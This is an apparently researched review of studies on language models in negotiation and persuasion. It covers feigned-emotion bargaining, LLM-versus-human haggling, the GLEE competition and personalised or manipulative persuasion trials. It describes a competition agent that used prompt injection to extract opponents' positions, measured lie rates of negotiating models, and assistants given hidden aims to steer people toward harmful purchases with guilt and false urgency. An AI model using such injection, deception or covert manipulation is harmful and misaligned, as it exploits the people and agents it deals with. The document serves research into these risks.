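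UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment with more than 1,200 participants in which people who talked to a chatbot that expressed empathy reported less anger than those whose chatbot didn't. If anger causes mistakes, an empathetic chatbot would make its users harder to exploit.

### Language models that fake emotions for each other

Language models can express any emotion in words, and researchers can cheaply run thousands of negotiations between them. For *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models. A model that pretended to be desperate improved its payoff by 20% against a standard version of GPT-4.

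In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned each buyer and seller model one of six emotional states and had them negotiate the sale of 350 consumer products. Angry buyers reached a deal in 0.39% of negotiations, compared with 28.91% for happy buyers. In half of the negotiations, the researchers set the buyer's budget below the seller's lowest acceptable price, so no deal was possible unless a model broke its instructions.

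Sellers lowered their prices about three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones, but the angry buyers almost always refused. Fearful buyers got an average discount of 17.4% when they reached a deal, compared with 10.1% for happy buyers, but fearful buyers reached a deal in only 3.5% of negotiations. Averaged over all negotiations, including the failures, happy buyers saved about 2.9% of the retail price and fearful ones about 0.6%.

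These differences partly reflect how the researchers described the emotions. For anger, for instance, they told the model to respond firmly and resist aggressive requests for discounts. A model that follows this instruction will bargain stubbornly whether or not its anger affects the other side. Luca and colleagues got similar results when they named the emotion without adding instructions, but the word "anger" may also lead a model to refuse more often.

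### How EvoEmo evolves a sequence of emotions

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoEmo*, looked for sequences of emotions that work well. Their method controls a buyer model by adding an instruction such as "You feel angry" before each message. A policy is mainly a table of the probabilities of moving from each of seven emotional states to each of the others, or of staying in the same state.

The search starts with a population of policies built from random sequences of emotions. Each policy bargains with a seller model while a third model decides whether they have reached a deal. A failed negotiation scores zero. A successful one scores, apart from a constant factor,

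b / (1 + log e),

where b is the buyer's savings as a share and e is the number of rounds. With natural logarithms, saving 40% in six rounds scores 0.143, and saving the same amount in ten rounds scores 0.121.

Policies with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation. The program cuts two parents' sequences at the same point and joins the start of one to the end of the other. For example, angry–angry–sad–neutral and happy–happy–sad–surprised could produce angry–angry–sad–surprised. It also replaces a few emotions at random, then updates the probabilities to fit the new sequences. The best policies carry over to the next generation unchanged, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving.

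Long and colleagues tested the method on 20 scenarios taken from a dataset of bargaining over Craigslist advertisements, using GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 as buyers and sellers. Newer models have since replaced all three. The buyers improved quickly over the first few generations:

| Generations of selection | Buyer's savings | Negotiations ending in a deal | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
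| 1 | 11.4% | 90% | 9.5 |
| 3 | 35.4% | 99% | 7.1 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 100% | 6.0 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 100% | 5.5 |

Buyers using the evolved policies saved more than buyers with no assigned emotion or a single fixed one. Buyers who were always angry or sad often saved more than those with no assigned emotion, but more of their negotiations failed. Buyers who were always happy saved less. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare EvoEmo with random sequences of emotions, so some of its advantage could come from variety alone.

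Angry buyers did far better here than in Luca and colleagues' experiment, probably because Long and colleagues told both sides to consider accepting, or meeting halfway, once their prices were within $10 of each other. This made an angry buyer much less likely to end up without a deal.

### Why beating a model is no evidence about people

The sellers in EvoEmo sometimes behaved in ways no sensible person would. In one exchange over a chandelier listed at $120, the buyer aggressively offered $117 and told the seller to take it or leave it. Instead of accepting, the seller offered to go down to $115 if the buyer paid that day. A policy that evolves against such sellers may learn to exploit mistakes that people don't make. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary similarly lost much of its effect when they had trained it against the wrong model of learning.

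Long and colleagues argue that emotional words affect a language model because its training text associates them with particular kinds of reply. People, by contrast, seem to treat anger as evidence about the other side's limit, and largely ignore it when they know it comes from a program. A sequence of emotions that wins discounts from a model might therefore get none from a shopkeeper, or might end the conversation.

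The 2026 studies that do involve people mostly address other questions. In *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), people expressed emotions to ChatGPT while working on two tasks. ChatGPT's answers improved more when people praised it than when they stayed neutral, and anger produced a smaller improvement. This suggests that a negotiating program could itself be vulnerable to a customer's flattery or anger.

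In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had people bargain live with either another person or a GPT-based agent. In one condition, the agent's earnings could affect another participant. The experiment did not compare an agent that feigns emotion with one that doesn't. An experiment on feigned emotion would also have to vary whether people know they face a program, because in de Melo and colleagues' 2013 experiment, anger lost almost all of its effect when people knew this.

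## Negotiation studies: language models against people

Anger is one clue to how far a negotiator will go, but a program can also use offers, refusals and delays, which don't require it to recognise any emotion. Language models can now beat trained students at haggling over a price. They can do this without modelling the individual student, and very little research tests whether such a model would help.

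### What a bargainer needs to infer

When the only issue is money, the other side's reservation price matters most. A car seller who knew that a buyer would pay up to 12,000 dollars could ask for nearly that much.

When a negotiation covers several issues, a bargainer also needs to know the other side's priorities. Suppose an employer can offer a job candidate either $5,000 more in salary or a start date two months later, and both cost the employer the same. If the later date is worth $8,000 to the candidate, offering it makes agreement more likely and leaves the employer room to ask for something in return. An employer who doesn't find this out may offer the $5,000 and still lose the candidate.

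Patience matters because waiting is costly. In a standard model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, and each player's money loses some of its value every round. Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, gives the proposer's equilibrium share as

(1 − b) / (1 − ab),

where a is the fraction of its value that the proposer's money keeps from one round to the next, and b is the same fraction for the opponent. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.8, the proposer gets 71%. If both are 0.9, the proposer gets only 53%, so a proposer who underestimates the opponent's patience will ask for too much.

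### Learning from a refused offer

Suppose the car seller would accept 9,000 dollars and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be 10,000, 11,000 or 12,000. The seller asks for 10,900 and the buyer refuses.

The strictest way to learn from this is to assume that a buyer accepts any price below their limit. The refusal then rules out 11,000 and 12,000, so the limit must be 10,000. The Bayesian agents (programs that update probabilities as evidence arrives) built by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, discard possibilities in this way, and Arnold's program also treats a refused price as a firm bound. But real buyers often refuse a good price in the hope of a better one. The seller can allow for this by estimating how often each kind of buyer would refuse:

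| Buyer's limit | Probability before | Chance of refusing $10,900 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 33% | 100% | 48% |
| $11,000 | 33% | 70% | 33% |
| $12,000 | 33% | 40% | 19% |

To get the last column, the seller multiplies each earlier probability by the chance of refusing, then divides by the sum of those products, 70%. If the next price is final and the buyer will accept anything up to their limit, asking for $11,000 succeeds 52% of the time and earns $1,048 on average, while asking for $10,000 is certain to earn $1,000. The strict rule would have led the seller to ask for $10,000.

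The invented refusal rates in the third column are the opponent model, and they are hard to get right. A buyer who understands the seller's reasoning has an incentive to refuse more often. If buyers always refuse the first price whatever their limit, a refusal reveals nothing about it. Designers already take this into account when building programs. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL)* (2026), part of an annual competition for negotiating programs, rewarded entrants for misleading their opponents as well as for the deals they made.

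### People and models under the same rules

Qian and colleagues had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar, so two players could both gain by swapping. They took turns proposing swaps, couldn't talk, and kept their gains as real money. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and Bayesian agents, without mixing the three types.

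The Bayesian agents proposed the swap with the highest expected gain, based on its profit and the chance that someone would accept. They asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often refused, but the agents still achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain. People and GPT-4o achieved 54% to 69%, and Gemini 42% to 45%. People mostly proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, while the language models tended to offer more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one.

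These scores don't show that the Bayesian agents would exploit people. They measure the group's total gains, so a swap that moves a dollar from one player to another leaves the score unchanged. The Bayesian agents' opponent model was also correct by design, since every opponent accepted any profitable swap. People turn down profitable offers that seem unfair, and an agent that took such a refusal as a sign of a low valuation would misjudge what the person values.

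*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with earlier records of people negotiating the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000. When copies of the same model negotiated with each other, the typical price was $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

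The models also responded poorly to changes in bargaining power. Shah and colleagues varied how urgently each side needed a deal and how good its alternatives were. With full information about the house, GPT-4.1-nano typically settled at $235,000 and GPT-4o-mini at $225,000, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. The researchers conclude that the models fix on extreme prices and don't adapt, and that more capable models don't negotiate better.

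The instructions may explain part of this. In the tests of bargaining power, they gave the buyer a target price of $225,000, so a buyer that stuck to this figure may just have been following instructions. The study also covered only four small models from one company, so it can't establish whether more capable models negotiate better. Tests of newer models suggest that they do.

### GPT-5 against business students

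*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 against MBA students at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, the students sold a property to GPT-5. Across the 68 deals in the main analysis, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus, the difference between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept.

In the other exercise, the two sides negotiated seven terms of a job offer. The students had just received coaching for this kind of problem, and they took 53.8% of the surplus in 40 deals, a lead small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 therefore had a clear advantage only in the price negotiation. Some of that advantage could come from the buyer's role, because the students always played the seller and the study has no results for students selling to other students.

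The researchers also measured how well two copies of a model cooperate when negotiating a job offer. On a measure of joint gains, pairs of students scored 0.874, GPT-5 scored 0.960 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.800. In negotiations between different models, Gemini 3 Pro's lie rate was 39.9% and Grok 4's was 11.3%, and models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the results are better evidence of language models' abilities than of their limits.

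### What people expect from a machine

A model of human opponents has to include how they treat machines. In Osaka, Fu and colleagues had 78 participants play ten rounds of a bargaining game, either with one another or with GPT-5.4. The players take turns proposing how to divide 100 points, for up to three stages. Each delay reduces the first player's points to 60% of their previous value and the second player's to 40%.

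Two perfectly selfish players would reason backward. In the last stage, the first player could take everything, which would be worth 36 after two delays. In the second stage, the second player would have to offer 60, which would also be worth 36 to the first player after one delay. The second player would keep 40, worth 16 after the same delay, so the first player would need to offer only 16 in the first stage. Almost nobody offered that little, and GPT-5.4 offered exactly 40 in 253 of 260 games.

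| | Person against person | Person against GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 whose earnings might go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People accepting opening offers below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered less to the machine than to other people, but accepted low offers from both about equally often. When the machine's earnings might go to another participant, they accepted almost all of its low offers. A sales program could exploit this by claiming that its profit supports a family business. The evidence is weaker than the statistical test suggests, because the test treats repeated decisions by the same 26 people in each group as independent.

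GPT-5.4 had no memory of earlier rounds and nearly always made the same offer, so the study doesn't test whether a machine can exploit individuals. GPT-5.4 also made errors. In the ordinary condition, it refused 20 offers, all of which it would have done better to accept. In its counteroffers, it proposed to keep an average of 42 points, worth only 17 after the delay. The person lost too, because the other 58 points were worth only 35.

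*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) studied expectations more directly with a number-guessing game. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average guess, such as two-thirds. If everyone reasons perfectly and expects the same of others, everyone chooses zero. People guessed lower against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. They said they expected the models to reason well and to cooperate.

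Expecting a rational opponent can protect a person, because a machine that fakes mistakes can't mislead someone who plays the equilibrium strategy. But that person misses an opportunity when the machine really is weak. In a game where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, for example, the equilibrium guess of zero is a poor one if most of the others guess high.

Trust in a machine's accuracy is easier to exploit. Fu and colleagues cite experiments in which people adjusted their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were better informed. A car buyer who believes an opening price of $11,800 is a calculated market value may counter at $11,500 instead of $10,000. Someone who expects cooperation might also reveal their limit.

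Other expectations put the machine at a disadvantage. Osaka participants facing a machine were somewhat more likely than those facing a person to report probing for the lowest offer their counterpart would accept. Qian and colleagues suggest that people who discover how readily language models concede will start to demand more. The evidence on unfair offers conflicts. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated game in which people rejected unfair offers more often from an AI than from a person, while de Melo and colleagues cite experiments that found the opposite. A program with one fixed assumption about how people treat machines would therefore misjudge many people.

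### Warmth, and a trick that works only on machines

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents used the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, about 120,000 negotiations in total. GPT-4.5 rated how much warmth and dominance each set of instructions called for.

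Warm agents reached deals more often but got less from each one. In a hypothetical example, an agent that closes 80% of its negotiations and gets 45% of the surplus in each deal averages 36% of the surplus per negotiation, while one that closes 65% and gets 50% averages 32.5%. Dominant agents got more per deal, but their deals created less value for the two sides combined. The researchers didn't assign warmth at random, so warm instructions may also have been better in other ways.

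The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection. A language model receives both its own instructions and its opponent's messages as text, so it can follow a command in a message as if it were one of its instructions. Inject+Voss put commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their bargaining positions. Whenever an opponent then offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent replied, "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

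Voss meant the question for people, but the injected command depends on a flaw in how language models process text. A human seller can ignore an order to state their lowest price. Inject+Voss also left its opponents among the least satisfied in the competition. The agent with the best combined results considered its goals, limits and likely opponent before bargaining, and its instructions told it to guard against attempts to extract its strategy. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents.

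In a smaller part of the study, 259 people held 1,550 negotiations with the agents. People's satisfaction ratings correlated with the models' ratings (0.54), which suggests that people also like warm agents. Vaccaro and colleagues were still collecting data for this part and don't report how much the agents won from people.

### Opponent modelling in the GLEE competition

*GLEE* (2024) is a collection of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games based on economic models. In August 2026, its organisers held a month-long competition with $6,000 in prizes. In bargaining, two players divide a sum that shrinks with delay. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller try to agree on a price. In persuasion, a seller who can see each product's quality chooses whether to recommend it, and a buyer decides whether to buy, usually over 20 rounds. Scores compare a player's payoff with the payoffs of others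 in the same role and situation.

*Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes a program that based its demands on what earlier players had earned and used equilibrium theory mainly to limit them. In replays of recorded bargaining games, removing the adjustment for past earnings lowered the program's performance by three to four percentile points. Playing by equilibrium theory alone, without this adjustment or the other practical rules, lowered it by five to eight points in the replays where the records fixed every reply by the opponent. These figures are approximate because the recorded opponents couldn't react to new tactics.

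The researchers also modelled each opponent as having a cutoff, a share of the sum above which they accept any offer. Of the 19,454 opponents who had both accepted and refused offers, 93% behaved consistently with a single cutoff throughout the game. The program treated people as a separate type to allow for their dislike of unfair splits. It generally offered a known human at least 37% of the sum and a known program at least 26%. The 37% figure came from earlier experiments, not from the competition.

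One of the program's negotiation tactics clearly exploited opponents' errors. When both sides' reservation prices were public, the program demanded nearly the whole surplus in the next-to-last round. A perfect opponent would refuse, because it could then make the last offer and demand nearly everything itself. Opponents accepted 670 times out of 738. The program adopted the tactic after opponents had accepted it ten times out of ten, so it was exploiting a habit common among its opponents rather than the habit of an individual.

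*Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that ranked first, which made nearly all its decisions with ordinary code. GPT-5.5 studied finished games and revised the code over hundreds of versions. In negotiation, the program came to estimate which prices an opponent would accept, mirror sellers' concessions and keep profiles of opponents for later games. In bargaining, an early rule could make it accept an offer because the opponent called it final. Any opponent could have exploited this rule by bluffing, and a later version dropped it. The study doesn't measure how much the profiles or any other single change contributed.

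### What broke when opponents ignored the theory

Arnold's program estimated an opponent's patience from their demands. In one game, a single odd offer moved the estimate from 0.819 to 0.92, on a scale where 1 means that the opponent loses nothing by waiting. The program therefore treated the opponent as very patient and made a large concession. Arnold then limited how far early offers could move the estimate. With this limit, the average error after three consistent offers from a simulated rational opponent fell from 0.053 to 0.023.

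In the persuasion game, theory gives a rate at which a seller can recommend bad products before a buyer should stop listening, but Arnold's formula also wrongly assumed that buyers forget earlier rounds. Real opponents remembered, and one exposed lie could end their purchases for the rest of the game. The program had a similar problem as a buyer. It occasionally gave a dishonest seller another chance, and only 4.2% of those purchases turned out to be good, compared with 76.3% from sellers it trusted.

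In *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) tested lying in a randomised experiment. When buying everything was profitable on average, recommending every product raised sales from 61% to 81% of rounds. A perfectly rational buyer would have bought every time. When buying everything lost money, recommending every product lowered sales by seven percentage points compared with honest recommendations. Purchases also fell more over the course of a game than with an honest seller.

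They also randomly assigned negotiations to a program that set prices from learned patterns of acceptance or to one that followed a fixed schedule. The learned prices improved results by 7.1 percentile points across 21,168 games, mainly in games where both reservation prices were public. When the reservation prices were hidden and the players had several rounds, the learned prices did no better than the schedule. The data therefore helped the program predict how opponents would respond to a known surplus, but did not help it infer a hidden reservation price.

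Opponents also changed quickly. Over 18 hours, the same named opponents went from accepting 45% of nearly equal splits to accepting 33%. Predictions were best when the weight of each observation was halved every four hours. A more detailed model, which included the offer an opponent had just rejected, did no better than the simpler one and may have done worse. Galat and Rizoiu explain that they collected its data while opponents were becoming tougher, so the model underestimated the value of rejecting an offer and led the program to ask for too little and accept too readily.

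Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, addressed the shortage of data about any one opponent. Their predictor combines a large record of games between 13 language models with up to 16 games played by the new opponent. It also uses the internal activity of a small language model that reads the conversation so far, rather than that model's answer. In bargaining, adding this activity reduced the error in predicting the opponent's next offer by 14%. The full predictor also did better than a large language model asked directly for a prediction. All 91 opponents in the test were programs built by students, so it isn't clear that 16 games would reveal as much about a person.

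### How much of the GLEE pool was human

ACL's call for entries, *GLEE Competition* (2026), invited people to play through a web interface as well as to submit programs. The competition papers describe a mix of people and programs but don't give the proportion of people. In one of Srivastava and Aqlan's tests, about half the opponents were known programs, and the program being tested had no information about whether the others were people.

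People were probably a small minority of the opponents, because Srivastava and Aqlan's four agents played about 349,000 games between them. If a tenth of these had been against people and had taken five minutes each, people would have spent about 2,900 hours playing this one team's agents. The results are therefore mainly evidence about how to exploit other programs.

### Separating skill from exploitation

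Of these studies, Zhu and colleagues' came closest to testing whether modelling the opponent helps against real people. They randomly assigned students in the property negotiation to ordinary GPT-5 or to a version with two extra steps before each message. One step tracked what the student seemed to want, and the other planned tactics. GPT-5's average share was higher with the extra steps, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

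With only 34 negotiations for each version, the comparison was too small to rule out a useful effect. If the shares typically varied by 20 percentage points between negotiations, an experiment of this size would miss a real gain of 10 points almost half the time. The comparison also tested tracking and planning together, so it could not separate their effects. Even a clear gain might have come from finding terms that suited the student rather than from exploitation.

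Arnold isolated the effect of the opponent model more cleanly, but used scripted opponents. Replacing the model's estimates with fixed assumptions barely changed the average score in bargaining (from 0.238 to 0.234) or negotiation (from −0.251 to −0.262). In persuasion, the score rose from 0.269 to 0.312 without the model, because the model's caution toward dishonest sellers also made the program miss good purchases. In the live competition, Arnold's program usually met an opponent only once or twice, so it had little chance to learn about individual opponents.

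A direct test would have people negotiate several times with the same program. Before the last negotiation, the program would randomly receive either that person's earlier record or a stranger's. If it won more with the person's own record, the researchers could check whether it had made offers that would do worse against a perfect bargainer. ANAC's *HAN* (2026), a league in which programs negotiate with people, gives separate awards for the advantage a program gains and for how people rate it. But its rankings compare whole programs, so a winner may have modeled its opponents better or used a better strategy for everyone.

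## Persuasion trials: does knowing the person help

To measure the gain from personalisation, persuasion researchers give a language model information about some of the people it talks to but not others, then compare how far each group's opinions move. Most negotiation studies lack this comparison.

Such a gain doesn't necessarily come from exploitation. Suppose someone opposes a tram line because they think it will cost £500 million, when it will really cost £200 million. A persuader who knows this can start by correcting the figure, which would change a careful reasoner's mind too. But inventing a deadline for someone who panics under time pressure would be exploitation. Most trials measure only how far opinions move, which doesn't distinguish correcting a mistake from exploiting a weakness.

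### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers randomly gave each person a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. People rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

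When GPT-4 had the personal details, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent without them. That increase would raise a 40% chance to 55%. When GPT-4 didn't have the details, the odds were 21.9% higher than the same human baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human debaters didn't benefit from the details.

The test of personalisation is the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4, each of which debated 150 people. The odds were 48.7% higher for the version given personal details. The original paper reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error, as Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Author Correction*. The corrected p-value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The trial therefore suggests that personalisation helps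 but doesn't establish it.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites the larger figure, 81.2%, as the effect of personalisation. That figure also includes any advantage GPT-4 would have over human persuaders without using personal details.

### Personal details against facts and training

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger test, in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

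They personalised the conversations in three ways. The first put the person's initial rating and written reasons into the model's instructions. The second trained the model further on conversations that came with this information and nine facts about each person, such as age and party. The third used a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

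The researchers also used a reward model without personal details and varied the models' size and instructions. The table shows how many points each change added and the size of the effect without it.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Instruction to provide facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
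| Reward model, with open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.50 | 8.6 |

Personal information increased persuasion by about 5%, and no method of using it added more than one point. The sample was large enough to distinguish the gain from zero, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64 points.

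Like the learner models that researchers have used to steer people's choices through rewards, the reward model predicts how people will react. It was trained on 56,283 conversations and could also use what the current person had already said. With open-source models, it increased persuasion five times as much as personal details did. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it helped commercial models less because those models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much.

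The reward model may simply have selected better arguments. It led the open-source models to make 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. Across persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. If that relationship is causal, the extra claims explain only about a third of a point, and the source of the other two points is unclear.

Facts persuaded people more than most psychological techniques did. When told to provide evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Moral reframing (presenting an issue in terms of the listener's values) and deep canvassing persuaded people less than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

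However, the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Few people can check 25 claims in nine minutes, so a model that makes that many may be exploiting that limit as well as informing people. The opinion ratings don't show how much of the effect came from false claims. A month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion.

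### Why the two trials can differ

The results look further apart than they are, partly because the trials use different units. If opinions on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to an increase in the odds of about 3%, which is inside Salvi and colleagues' corrected confidence interval. Their trial was too small to distinguish a 3% increase in the odds from a 100% increase.

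Personalisation may also help more in a debate. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had room for few arguments and the choice of arguments mattered more. A model that can make 25 claims will probably include some that suit the listener even without personalisation.

What people write also gives a model information about them. In the political conversations, people could explain their own views, so even a model without a profile soon had information it could use. In the debates, people defended a side the researchers had assigned, so their arguments may have revealed little about what they thought. If so, six personal details would add more than they would in a political conversation.

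Tailoring has also failed to help in single messages. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts found that messages GPT-4 tailored using up to nine personal attributes were no more persuasive on average than a good generic message. The survey argues that researchers should ask which form of personalisation works best, because a persuader with more information has more options. In principle it can always use the generic message instead, but this option helps only if it can recognise when the information is wrong or unhelpful.

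### The cost of a wrong profile

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested the effect of having wrong information about the reader. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, each participant read six short posts from cancer charities and divided a real ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited a person with the opposite profile.

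In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts with the wrong profile. The gain over generic posts was about a quarter of a cent. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both experiments, so they can't explain why personalised posts raised more only in the second. The second experiment did use new human writers, who wrote the personalised posts for people like themselves.

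Readers in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its generic posts 4.94 and its wrongly personalised posts 4.55. By this measure, using a correct profile did not make the posts more persuasive, but using a wrong one made them less so. A wrong opponent model also hurt performance in poker. Real profiles are seldom completely wrong, however, so their errors probably reduce persuasiveness by less.

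### Heart rate and pupil size

A person's feelings, unlike their age or politics, may change during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo, by then an old model, argued against an opinion they held. In two of the conversations, the chatbot received the measurements after each reply and was instructed to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The researchers told people about this only after the second conversation.

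Before people knew whether the chatbot had the measurements, they rated its persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it did and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved toward the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 cases with the measurements and 12 of 46 without. If larger trials confirm this, reading a person's reactions helps a chatbot persuade them far more than knowing their age or political party does.

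The measurements may not be why people found the chatbot more convincing, because the version without them also lacked the instructions to infer feelings and adapt its tone. The chatbot asked a question in 68% of its replies with the measurements and 92% without, so perhaps it was more convincing because it made more statements. A fairer comparison would have given the chatbot the same instructions and a stranger's heart rate. The researchers also didn't test whether the chatbot inferred anyone's emotions correctly.

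### A hidden aim, with and without tactics

In the political trials, any movement toward the model's side counted as persuasion, whether or not it was good for the person. Sabour and colleagues measured movement toward choices they had designed to be harmful. Their 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that might not exist and a cheap one with expensive subscription fees.

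People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant tried to help. Another had a hidden aim of steering the person to a particular harmful option, for which it scored 100 points. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt and false urgency. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option or to the good one.

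| | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The study's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases, 35.8% with the neutral assistant and 62.3% with the one that had a hidden aim. The conclusion is still that the hidden aim had a large effect and that the list of tactics did not increase it.

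Modelling people may still be useful. Both manipulative versions were told to reason about the person's beliefs, desires and emotions, and about the weaknesses associated with their personality. The trial therefore shows only that a list of tactics didn't help a model that was already looking for weaknesses. It can't estimate how much the personality test scores helped, because all three versions, including the neutral one, had them.

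This trial comes closer than the political trials to measuring exploitation, because the manipulative assistants profited only when people chose badly. But the choices were hypothetical, and people spending their own money might have looked for reviews. The products also had no brand names, so people had little to rely on besides a short description and the assistant's advice.

Most people didn't seem to notice an ulterior motive. In the purchase scenarios, 86.8% of those whose assistant had only a hidden aim found it helpful. When describing their experience, 13.2% of that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also used the tactics and none of those with the neutral assistant. The 13.2% and 28.9% match 5 and 11 people out of 38, so the difference could be due to chance. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten people in any group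 mentioned such signs.

Tactics may matter more in other tasks. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority, urgency and what other people do changed how often people complied with a model, even when the tasks were comparable. Some of the change in behaviour lasted a week.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google DeepMind (2026), the researchers' employer, describes the tests as simulated misuse. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either talked to the model or read cards that favoured one side.

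In both versions of the conversation, the model had a hidden goal. In one, it was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, while in the other it was told not to deceive people or invent information. Afterwards, people could give up some of their bonus pay to support their decision. In the policy experiments, for instance, they could donate up to $3 or the local equivalent to a campaign group. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but people learned this only at the end, so their decisions seemed to have real stakes.

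Both versions changed opinions on policy and investment more than the cards did, but the investment experiments were the only ones in which they made people more willing to commit money. The results were weaker on health, where the version with manipulative instructions reversed more people's opinions than the cards did, but the other version strengthened existing opinions less often than the cards did.

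Comparing a conversation to cards doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, because conversation itself is persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trial, talking to a model changed opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message from it. Comparing the two versions of Gemini is more informative. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% otherwise, yet the results didn't differ significantly. In the investment experiments, more people became surer of their existing opinions when the model was told to manipulate them.

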